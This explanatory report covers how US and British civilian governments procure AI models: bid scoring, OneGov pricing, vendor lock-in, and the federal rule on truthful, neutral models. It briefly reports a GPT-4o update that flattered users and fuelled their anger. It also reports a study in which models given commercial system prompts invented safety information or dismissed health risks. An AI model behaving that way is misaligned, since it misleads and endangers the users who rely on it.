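# What civilian governments select for when they buy AI models

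## How does a government choose and buy an AI model?

Governments buy AI through public procurement, the process they also use to buy other goods and services from outside suppliers, such as school buses and office furniture. Civilian agencies buy large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft documents, answer questions from the public, summarize case files and write software. Few agencies could build such a model themselves. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, five of which had no capacity to develop their own AI.

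An agency that buys a model also buys its behavior, meaning its outputs, actions and refusals in use. Price, hosting and ownership are separate matters, and a buyer can care a great deal about them without asking about behavior. Safety properties are features of behavior that limit harm, such as honesty, resistance to misuse, reliable refusal of dangerous requests, or staying within instructions. Whether a vendor has any reason to supply these properties to a government depends on what the government asks for and when in the purchase it asks.

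### The stages of a purchase

A purchase begins when agency staff write down what they need. In the US, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directs each federal agency to assemble a team from several departments, list the likely risks, and judge early whether the system will have "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the main basis for a decision that seriously affects, for example, someone's rights, housing, credit, job or safety. A risk that nobody lists at this stage can easily go unaddressed for the rest of the purchase. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, staff bought a chatbot service without ever discussing with the vendor that it might give people false information.

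The agency then publishes a solicitation (in Europe, usually a "tender"), which describes the need, the documents a bid must contain and how officials will judge it. In it, the agency has to turn general principles into requirements that a vendor can meet or miss. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a case-handling system, where "human oversight" becomes a requirement that an official can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The paper proposes this scheme but leaves testing it on real purchases to later work.

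When the bids arrive, officials first reject any that miss a mandatory condition, however good the rest of the bid is. Security is a common condition. For example, US agencies may buy cloud-based AI only from providers that have, or are in the process of getting, authorization from FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services.

Officials score the remaining bids against published award criteria. A procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how this worked for one technology purchase. Ten city employees separately gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to compare scores and invited the top three vendors to give a live demonstration. OMB's written rules go further and require federal agencies to test proposed systems before the award "to the greatest extent practicable". The cities, however, often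 had to sign a contract before they could access the product.

The contract makes the winning offer binding. Both sides usually start with templates from their own lawyers, and the small print can matter. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. For federal AI contracts, OMB requires terms that let the agency evaluate the system regularly, with test data that the vendor cannot see. It also encourages agencies to require vendors to correct unacceptable behavior and to return to the previous version of a system when a new one performs worse.

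Before the system goes live, the agency checks that it does what the contract promises, a step called acceptance. Abbasi and colleagues suggest having representative users work through realistic scenarios, which would show, for instance, whether a caseworker under time pressure can find the override button. Acceptance covers only one version of the product, and vendors of language models replace versions often, so the agency also has to monitor the system in use.

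When the contract ends, the agency renews it or leaves. OMB advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them retire a system and to plan how they will get their data back. Without these plans, a buyer ends up in vendor lock-in, where changing supplier costs more than staying with a worse one. Several of the city employees regretted terms they had agreed to, but only after harms had appeared, and cities seldom renegotiated.

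### Frameworks, resellers and bundled products

Many agencies never go through this sequence. A central purchasing body can negotiate prices and terms once, in a framework agreement, and let other agencies order from it. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) does this mainly through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of commercial products that agencies can buy at pre-negotiated prices, according to Washington Technology's *GSA adds global AI providers to the schedule* (2025). GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in August 2025. Agencies would otherwise have spent months negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). Any requirements for model behavior that GSA writes into the framework apply to every agency that orders through it, and those agencies can easily miss requirements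 that GSA leaves out.

An agency that orders an AI model may not deal directly with its developer. In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI) listed offers for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, each with an instruction to contact a reseller. A reseller holds its own government contract and sells other companies' products through it, as the distributor Carahsoft does for the AI company Scale AI. Agencies can also order ChatGPT through cloud marketplaces, under an agreement that GSA announced with OpenAI in 2026. Some products use other companies' models. For example, the search service Perplexity, which GSA also offers, runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own.

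Each intermediary makes the buyer's contact with the model's developer less direct. A reseller can pass on the developer's documents but cannot retrain the model. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) acknowledges that when an agency buys through an intermediary, what it can learn about the model or change in it depends on whether the developer will cooperate through that intermediary.

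Governments can also acquire AI without issuing a tender. Vendors add AI features to office software that an agency already has under contract, and staff in several of the seven cities struggled to switch these features off. OMB's instructions to federal agencies on buying AI exempt common commercial products, such as word processors, that have embedded AI but serve substantial other purposes. City employees also used free tools, bought cheap subscriptions on a government purchasing card, accepted donated systems, or "piggybacked" on a contract that another government had signed. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by such routes, without competitive solicitation. Their study can't establish the national share, because it covered only seven cities, which were mostly large and found through personal contacts. The finding still matters to anyone who hopes to use tenders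 to influence which AI governments use, because a tender's requirements don't apply to a tool that an employee bought with a card.

### Gate, score and clause

Where a purchase does follow the full sequence, a demand about model behavior can enter it in three places.

| Place | When it applies | What a buyer can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility gate | Before scoring | Exclude every bid below a minimum | No reward for doing better than the minimum |
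| Award criterion (score) | During scoring | Reward better behavior by degrees | At a low weight, a small price difference outweighs it |
| Contract clause | After the award | Require good behavior throughout the contract, with a remedy for breach | No effect unless someone checks and enforces |

A buyer can combine these methods. European buyers of cloud services have used digital sovereignty both as a minimum level and as a source of points. Digital sovereignty means a state's ability to run its systems without depending on foreign companies or foreign law. OMB's rule that federal language models be truthful and politically neutral works mainly as a contract clause, since a vendor that breaks it and refuses to correct the fault can lose the contract.

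A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. A city wants an assistant for its benefits office. It gives price 40% of the marks, safety 5%, and everything else, such as ease of use and the project plan, 55%. Vendor A bids $1,000,000 and vendor B bids $930,000. The lowest bid scores 100 for price and the other scores proportionally less, so B gets 100 and A gets 93. On a test of safety properties, A scores 90 and B scores 40. Both score 70 on everything else.

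| | Weight | A's mark | A's points | B's mark | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40% | 93 | 37.2 | 100 | 40.0 |
| Safety | 5% | 90 | 4.5 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Everything else | 55% | 70 | 38.5 | 70 | 38.5 |
| Total | | | 80.2 | | 80.5 |

A's lead of 50 marks on safety earns it 2.5 points (0.05 × 50), but B wins because its lead of 7 marks on price earns 2.8 (0.40 × 7). At these weights, one mark on price is worth eight on safety. Even the largest possible lead on safety, 100 marks, would earn only 5 points, the same as a lead of 12.5 marks on price. For A to win, the city would have to raise the weight of safety above 5.6%, taking the extra weight from the criteria on which the bids tie.

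Suppose the city instead sets a gate that rejects any bid with a safety mark under 60. B drops out before anyone scores its price, and A wins although it costs $70,000 more. But if B returns to the next tender with a safety mark of exactly 60 and the same price, it gets 81.5 points and beats A again. The gate has raised the lowest safety mark by 20, which may be what the city most needed, but it gives vendors almost no reason to go beyond 60. A very strict gate may also leave only one bidder, which would then have little reason to keep its price down.

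The gate and the score don't bind the vendor once the model changes, so the city also needs a contract clause. For example, a clause could let the city repeat the safety test after every update and stop payment if the mark falls below 60. A clause can also work as a gate if the city rejects a vendor that refuses to sign it. Whether the city does so depends on who holds the authority. In one city in the interview study, policy made an AI review a condition of purchase, and the IT director turned down a product after its vendor called basic performance figures proprietary. Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed the city's standards.

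### How other customers press on model behavior

Companies and individuals put pressure on AI vendors without any of this paperwork, by choosing between products, complaining, giving ratings, and leaving.

A company's reputation can influence which AI model buyers choose. Fortune (2026) credits the AI company Anthropic's emphasis on safety with reassuring corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors' products. Those buyers had other reasons to want them, including the models' skill at writing code, so it is hard to tell how many sales came from Anthropic's reputation for safety.

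Feedback is faster, and it can make a model worse as well as better. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Customer complaints helped prompt OpenAI to start withdrawing the update three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

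Exit, meaning that the government stops using a product, is the threat that backs up the other two. It works when the product is easy to drop. For example, one of the seven cities stopped paying for the video service Zoom because its AI notetaker made staff uneasy.

Some writers infer from these pressures that useful AI will have to be well behaved. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that market forces and regulation will shape AI's values more than developers' own values will, because companies generally give customers what they want or lose to companies that do. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense. It cites self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo came out ahead of the more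 aggressive Cruise and Uber's lax self-driving unit.

The inference holds only if buyers notice bad behavior, are harmed by it, and can switch. Self-driving cars meet the first condition unusually well, because a crash is visible and people know whose car it was. Even there, regulators added to the market pressure by revoking Cruise's license. The same essay acknowledges that consumers find safety hard to assess, and that market forces arguably failed with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product.

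The condition about cost is the weakest of the three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms fall on third parties. The victim of a fake intimate image, for example, is not the customer of the company whose model produced it. Sometimes the harmed person uses the model but somebody else buys it. A business that builds a chatbot on a purchased model writes its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's request. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) put commercial goals into such prompts and found that six of eight leading models of the time failed catastrophically in 17 to 41% of scenarios, for example by inventing safety information or dismissing serious health risks. Claude Opus 4.5 had no such failures, so a developer can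 train a model to resist a paying customer's instructions, but the pressure from that customer was against doing so.

Supply chains weaken the incentive further. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. More safety training data lowers each firm's unit cost by reducing errors, with diminishing returns. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then add safety training of their own and compete. The provider may invest too little because it pays for its safety work in full but gets only part of the benefit through bargaining. The firms, which bear the cost of accidents, tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. The model assumes that accidents cost the provider nothing directly,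 and it leaves out catastrophic risks. Within those limits, it suggests that customers put the most pressure on the company they buy from directly, which for an agency is often a reseller or a software firm.

### What is different about a public buyer

One city employee described the staff as stewards of residents' taxes, and several employees recalled giving up an AI system because it cost too much. The standard procedures that guard against favoritism also make it awkward to pay extra for a quality that nobody can quantify.

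The people a public system affects are often not its users. For example, when a caseworker uses a benefits assistant, the decision affects the claimant. A borrower rejected by one bank's software can try another bank, but the claimant has no other benefits office to go to and may not know that a model was involved. Claimants' feedback therefore has to come through appeals, courts and elected representatives.

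Officials answer to politicians and auditors. An auditor can easily confirm that evaluators followed the published scoring weights, but it is much harder to confirm that a model is honest. The cheapest eligible bid is therefore probably the safest to defend. Politicians can add aims that few private customers share, such as the US policy of buying American AI wherever the law allows. They can also demand protection for third parties, which private customers rarely pay for.

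State demand can therefore relate to market pressure in different ways. It *reinforces* market pressure if the behavior that helps a vendor win public contracts also helps it win or keep private ones. For example, a tender that scores accuracy reinforces market pressure if companies also ask for accurate answers in their contracts and complaints.

Government demand *distorts* market pressure if it rewards different behavior than the market does. The test here is whether a vendor has to supply something that its other customers ignore or would pay to avoid. Distortion in this sense isn't necessarily harmful. If customers didn't care whether models refused to make fake intimate images of strangers, a government that rewarded those refusals would distort the market, and the public would be better off.

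A government replaces market pressure if its rules decide which models may be sold. If a vendor that refuses the government's requirements loses only the government's business, the state is still one customer among many. But if the vendor can no longer lawfully offer its model to the public, as under China's registration system for generative AI services, the state has taken over part of the customers' role.

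A tender decided on price alone does none of these things, because it rewards no behavior. A requirement that does reward behavior may change only the government's own copy of the product, since a vendor can often meet it with a special system prompt for government accounts and leave the model everyone else uses as it was. A spillover is a change that a government's requirement causes in the product for other customers. Showing one requires evidence that the product changed after the requirement appeared and that the vendor would not have made the change anyway, for its other customers or for reasons of its own.

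## How much do governments spend on AI models, and how far do price and lock-in decide?

There is no reliable public total for what civilian governments spend on AI models. Agencies buy models through resellers, cloud accounts and office software, so the cost is often included in a larger bill and not listed separately. For the United States, the nearest official figure is the "$100+ billion" a year that GSA's *OneGov IT* page gives for all federal information technology, from databases to digital signatures. A few narrower figures allow a rough estimate, and they are small compared with what the leading developers earn from other customers.

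### Spending and users

Starting in August 2025, federal agencies could get several leading AI assistants almost free through OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating with software companies on behalf of the whole government. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people. If each order cost $1, the total was about $120. Some GSA pages list ChatGPT at $1 per agency and others at $1 per user, but even $1 for each of the 3.4 million people would total only $3.4 million. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune. That averages more than $3.4 million every half hour. These estimates exclude whatever agencies paid for models through cloud platforms.

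Spending should rise now that some agencies pay by usage. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that its new 40% discount will save the government $1 billion. Saving that much would take usage with a list price of $2.5 billion, for which governments would pay $1.5 billion. GSA lists the discount until January 2029, about nine quarters after it began, so governments would pay roughly $170 million a quarter, or 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This figure is rough because it rests on a company's forecast in a sales announcement, includes state and local governments, and assumes that the forecast covers the whole term.

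User figures are easy to misread because some count everyone with access, whether or not they have used the tools. GSA reported in September 2026 that its AI agreements had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is more than the entire federal civilian workforce, so the figure probably includes military staff or counts some people twice. OpenAI reports that over 1 million government employees have access to ChatGPT, and that its newest deal extends eligibility to about 23 million people at all levels of government, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude, and that use in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, but it doesn't give the starting level.

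A government contract matters more to a small vendor than to a large one. A hypothetical contract worth $40 million a year would add less than 0.1% to Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% to the revenue of a developer earning $200 million. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are closer to the smaller developer's position, because they court governments that want a supplier outside the United States. In December 2024, Canada's government also committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere obtain computing power, though this was a subsidy rather than a purchase. Developers in the smaller firm's position have good reason to build whatever their governments ask for. Anthropic or OpenAI could lose every civilian agency with little effect on their revenue, though they might care about the prestige or the growth they expect later.

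### From one dollar to half price

Before OneGov, agencies could order ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot, from GSA's catalog at $191 per user a year. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. In August 2025, GSA announced a new price of $1 per agency (GSA 2025). Less than a week later, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google followed with Gemini at $0.47. In September, GSA added Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, at $0.42 per organization (GSA 2025).

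The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were due to end on September 30, 2026. About a month before that, agencies had little public information about what they would pay afterwards. According to a reseller's page for Gemini, customers would have to renew at a per-user price. The reseller's page for Claude gave only the date access would end.

OpenAI then switched to charging by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Under the agreement that GSA announced on September 10, 2026, governments pay half the list price with no minimum order, and OpenAI waived its usual fee of $15 per user a month. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by one month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*) and then moved to token pricing as well. Google kept its near-free price and extended the deadline, first to November 15 and later to February 2027.

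| Developer | First OneGov price | GSA's listing on November 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |

Token pricing makes budgets harder to plan. In FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026), the analyst firm Gartner blames vendors for not making clear how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, says a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly.

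A discount on tokens doesn't guarantee the price of a finished task either. If a newer model uses three times as many tokens to summarize a case file, the summary at half price per token costs 1.5 times what it did with the old model at full price. Bot Mutiny's blog post *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reports that GSA's summary of the agreement lists "most-favored pricing", which is normally a promise that comparable customers won't get a better price. OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and the agreement has a checkpoint after one year. None of these terms limits how many tokens a task takes.

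Paying by usage, with no minimum spend, lets an agency send part of its work to a rival supplier without wasting licenses it has already bought.

### Did taxpayers save money?

GSA estimates that OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, $1.4 billion of it from AI. It says agencies used to negotiate separately and often paid different prices for the same software. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argues that this weakened the government's leverage and led to duplicate purchases and inconsistent terms. She also defends the near-free offers as a way for agencies to try a new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. That is reasonable, because a pilot is one of the few ways to find out whether a product suits the work.

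The size of the saving is more doubtful. $1.4 billion is $400 for each of 3.5 million employees, about twice the old yearly price of ChatGPT Enterprise. GSA must be counting several products per employee or comparing the offers with higher list prices. Either way, GSA seems to assume that the government would otherwise have paid for licenses on a very large scale. An agency that would have bought 500 licenses at $191 each has saved $95,500, even if the offer gave 20,000 people access.

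Agencies have bought too much software before. In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued 18 recommendations to nine agencies, asking each to track the licenses it used and compare them with what it had bought. An agency can't work out how much a discount has saved unless it knows how many licenses it needs.

The other objection is that the costs come after the savings. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, wrote in a March 2026 paper that agencies would face the true costs only after the promotion, along with dependence on the product and a weaker negotiating position. Federal purchasing rules already include a warning against "buying-in", where a company bids below its costs and expects to recover the loss through later contracts. Tillipman advised agencies to use the promotional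 period to settle renewal terms and make sure they could stop using the product. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, was less concerned and expected vendors to set renewal prices openly, based on the usage recorded during the promotion.

Tillipman was right that the price would jump, since going from a dollar to half of list price is a large increase for any agency that uses the models heavily. But OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed below full price and committed to a discount for more than two years, so the outcome so far is less harsh than a classic buying-in scheme. It will be easier to judge in 2028 and 2029, when the discounts end and agencies have had three years to build their work around these products.

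### What a price near zero does to competition

The made-up city tender, which gave price 40% of the total score, shows how badly ordinary scoring methods handle such prices. If one vendor bids $0.47 and another bids $1, the second gets 47 marks out of 100 for price, so it loses 21 of the tender's 100 points over a difference of 53 cents. A third vendor that bids $191,000 loses nearly all 40 points for price, and could have no chance of winning even if it were far more honest and reliable than the other two.

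Under OneGov, GSA accepted offers from all the large developers instead of picking one, and the prices were so low that no sensible official would choose on price. This could have helped agencies choose on quality, because an agency that can get Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for about $2.50 in total can run all three for a year and keep the best.

Yet trials favor the qualities users notice, such as speed and good writing. A caseworker who drafts letters with a model for a year may never see how it responds to a dangerous request, or learn how often it invents rules if nobody checks them. An agency would have to test for these behaviors deliberately, and it has little reason to when the model costs a dollar. GSA still expects agencies to follow normal ordering procedures for OneGov products, but federal rules generally let officials place very small orders without collecting competing quotes.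 An agency may then never write down a safety requirement that it would have put in a tender.

An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press made a related complaint in August 2025, arguing that a government in a race for speed only delivers harms faster. It doesn't show that the cheap products behaved worse than expensive ones would have, and agencies were getting the same leading models that companies paid for. The more defensible criticism is that GSA could offer developers the access to millions of workers that they wanted, but the main terms it announced in return concerned price, training and the protection of government data.

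Near-free prices also favor the vendors with the most money, because they shut out firms that can't afford to lose money for a year. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can treat a free year for the US government as a marketing expense, but a small company with a safer or more specialized product usually can't.

### How an agency becomes locked in

Lock-in starts with the data employees add to a product when they upload documents, save prompts that work well, and set up projects. Some also build agents, assistants that carry out multi-step tasks and may keep a memory of earlier work. *How Governments Are Buying AI Now*, from the training organization InnovateUS, lists agents, memory and workflows that can't move to another product as a risk for public buyers. An agency may be able to export its documents but still lose the agents and workflows it built to use them.

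The next layer is integrations, the connections between the model and the agency's other systems. Programmers write these connections for one vendor's interface and adjust their instructions to the model until it responds well. Some vendors help with this work. *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2026), a post for the reseller Carahsoft, advertised free help setting up a secure environment in Google's cloud as part of the $0.47 Gemini offer. The help saves the agency money but leaves it with a system that runs on Google's infrastructure.

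Staff also form habits around a tool, and Tillipman thinks these contribute more to lock-in than technical barriers do. In an August 2026 webinar, Tillipman said that losing the projects in a personal Claude account would be a reason to weep. If an agency withdraws a tool that people depend on, some of them will keep using it without permission. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27% of government professionals said they already used AI tools that their organization hadn't approved.

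Security rules add a delay, because a cloud-based product needs both FedRAMP authorization and the agency's own approval for use on its systems. The version of a rival product that an agency needs may not be authorized yet. In October 2026, for instance, Claude for Government had FedRAMP's "High" authorization, while Claude Enterprise, the ordinary business version, was still waiting for the "Moderate" level. GSA encourages agencies to reuse one another's security approvals, which shortens the wait for products that are already common in government but doesn't help new ones.

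Finally, a vendor can bundle AI with software that the agency already uses. Microsoft's OneGov offer in the spring of 2026 included a free year of its Copilot assistant and 70% off the cost of upgrading to a more expensive tier of Microsoft 365, its office software. An agency that accepts both may find after a year that it can't negotiate hard over the AI without being prepared to change its email and word processing software. However, the offer also waived Microsoft's fees for moving data out of its cloud, which lowered one barrier to leaving.

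The near-free AI deals have a precedent. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered the federal government free security upgrades for a limited time and sent consultants to install them. A ProPublica investigation found that the offer was designed to bring in billions of dollars and keep competitors out, and that agencies were effectively stuck once the trial ended because changing supplier would have been cumbersome and costly. In April 2026 ProPublica presented the episode as a warning about the AI deals. The comparison isn't exact, because an agency can run several AI assistants side by side more easily than several security systems, so it has a better chance of keeping an alternative available.

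### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. An agency has used vendor A's assistant for a year at almost no cost, and 2,000 employees rely on it. Vendor A now wants $1.2 million a year. Vendor B offers a product that does the same work and behaves better in safety tests, for $900,000 a year. To switch, the agency would have to pay these costs once:

| Cost of switching | Amount |
|---|---|
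| Moving documents, saved prompts and agents | $95,000 |
| Rebuilding five integrations at $40,000 each | $200,000 |
| Retraining 2,000 employees for 4 hours at $60 an hour | $480,000 |
| Security review of B's product | $150,000 |
| An extra month of B while A is still running | $75,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 |

Over a two-year contract, staying with A costs $2.4 million. Switching to B costs $2.8 million: $1.8 million for the product and the $1 million above. The agency stays with A, although B's product is cheaper and safer. If it had compared the same two prices before adopting either product, it would have chosen B, which was $600,000 cheaper.

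Vendor A could raise its price to $1.4 million a year, 56% more than B's, before the agency would save money by switching. At A's actual price, B's better behavior would justify switching only if the agency valued it at more than $400,000 over the two years, and few agencies put a dollar value on it.

Suppose the agency had prepared from the start by requiring exportable data and standard connections and getting a second product through its security review. Moving the data would then cost $20,000, the integrations would cost $50,000, and no new review would be necessary. The switching cost would fall to $625,000, but leaving would still cost $25,000 more than staying because retraining would cost the same. If employees had used both products during the free year and needed only two hours of retraining, switching would save $215,000.

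A longer contract would also help, since B's lower price pays back the original $1 million after three years and four months. But that is a long time to plan ahead in this market. Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the US Department of Transportation, told a forum that AI models' capabilities double roughly every seven months (Bennet 2026, *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*). That pace also makes lock-in risky, because the best product at the start of a contract may be well behind by the end.

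### When a department stayed

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its workforce access to Claude in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer. On October 19, 2026, less than two weeks before the offer ended, HHS gave notice that it would pay Anthropic, without an open competition, to continue the service. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, including chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. It described the award as limited and interim, until it could hold a competition among several suppliers.

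Other leading chatbots can do all of those things. Tillipman called the notice an apparent admission of dependence and questioned whether it justified skipping competition. She added that if switching was now too painful or expensive, the department had negotiated badly despite many warnings.

Price can't explain HHS's choice of Claude, since Grok was available to the department for $0.42 and Gemini for $0.47. HHS may have thought Claude was better, and its employees may have agreed. Without a competition, though, an outsider can't tell whether the department preferred Claude or stayed with it because switching seemed too hard.

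The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, had already shown that switching models was possible. Earlier in 2026, it began moving its own internal chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The move was probably easier than replacing Claude across a whole department, because employees could keep using Elsa while engineers changed the model underneath. It also took a White House order, which creates much more pressure to switch than a moderately better or safer rival does.

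### What the rules require

OMB anticipated this problem in its April 2025 purchasing memo, M-25-22. The memo directs agencies to pay attention to data portability (the ability to take data elsewhere) and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". In a footnote, OMB explains that interoperability includes open data formats and standard interfaces.

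Several of the memo's provisions address steps in the lock-in process. Agencies must have a process for deciding who owns what under an AI contract. OMB wants that process to cover continued access to whatever the agency needs to run and monitor the system, as well as licenses broad enough to prevent lock-in. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. This stops the incumbent from turning government data into an advantage that rivals can't match. Agencies should also use product demonstrations to look for signs of lock-in.

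The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after its publication. GSA happened to announce the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI deals in the eight weeks before that date. GSA presents the deals as supporting the memo. The memo also covers renewals and extensions of older contracts, so many agencies should have had to apply it in the autumn of 2026, but by then the free year had already built up the dependence that the memo was meant to prevent.

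The memo also does little about staff habits, the largest cost in the worked example, and its exemption for common commercial products with embedded AI means it doesn't cover some bundled tools. NetChoice (2025), a trade group for technology companies, wants Congress to go further. Its plan would fund a central inventory of software licenses and their use, require products to work together, and make agencies use more than one vendor, even if the second has only a small share. Some of the group's members would gain if agencies bought less from the dominant suppliers, but requiring a second vendor would directly address staff habits, since some employees would always know the alternative. Lawfare notes that portability is also among the many aims of GSA's draft contract clause for AI.

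### Britain's memoranda with AI developers

The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with the same companies, Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. These are legally non-binding statements of intent, not purchases. Both set out plans to explore uses of the company's models in public services and to cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models.

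Campaigners, including the legal group Foxglove, criticized the OpenAI memorandum as vague and warned that public data would be very valuable to the company. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, argued that Britain couldn't achieve the benefits of AI without firms like OpenAI. That is a reason for the government to work with AI developers, but it doesn't address the concern that a company that helps officials work out what they need will have an advantage when they come to buy.

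In January 2026, eleven months after its memorandum, Anthropic announced that the government had selected it to build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The memorandum may not have influenced that choice, and a pilot can end without a larger contract. But officials who want a real competition afterwards will face the costs in the worked example. They can reduce those costs more easily if they require exportable data and test a second model while the pilot is still small.

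## What does the US rule on politically neutral AI demand of a model?

Since December 2025, US federal agencies that buy a language model have had to require in the contract that its answers be truthful and politically neutral. The rule comes from an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, and a memo OMB issued that December to implement it. The order and memo make demands about model behavior, which is unusual in government purchasing, but vendors can meet most of these demands by providing documents.

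### The executive order

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), argues that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, so ideology built into a model can mislead them. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies. It says DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

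The order cites three incidents without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made such images for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if misgendering them was the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

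The first model was Google's Gemini, and the order attributes its behavior to training. In the Lawfare podcast *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein instead blamed a clumsy system prompt that told Gemini to make its pictures diverse. The difference matters because retraining a model is slow and expensive, whereas a vendor can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Two of the three incidents involved pictures, but the order applies only to language models. OMB asks agencies to extend the rule to image generators "where practicable".

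The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such ...". Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

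That last exception could be very wide. The order tells OMB to let vendors show their openness about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, test results or similar documents. Rozenshtein took this to mean that a company that discloses its system prompt counts as neutral, which makes the requirement much weaker. This reading is generous to vendors, because neither the ban on manipulating responses nor the truth-seeking requirement has an exception for disclosure.

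Contracts must also let the agency end the deal and charge the vendor the "decommissioning costs" if the vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period. This could weaken vendor lock-in. But the order doesn't specify whether those costs include retraining staff or only shutting the system down, and OMB's memo doesn't mention the costs.

### What vendors have to hand over

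OMB memo M-26-04 covers any language model that an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product. It exempts national security systems, models under a free open-source license, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. It repeats the two principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI".

Agencies must request four things from every vendor. The first is an acceptable use policy, which states what customers may and may not do with the model. The second is a model, system or data card, which usually summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests. The vendor must also supply tutorials or guides for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

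An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, for example if the public will talk to the model directly.

| Subject | What the agency can request |
|---|---|
| Training and instructions | Steps that affect factual accuracy; system prompts; what the safety filters block; attempts to provoke biased answers; any training done abroad; any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules |
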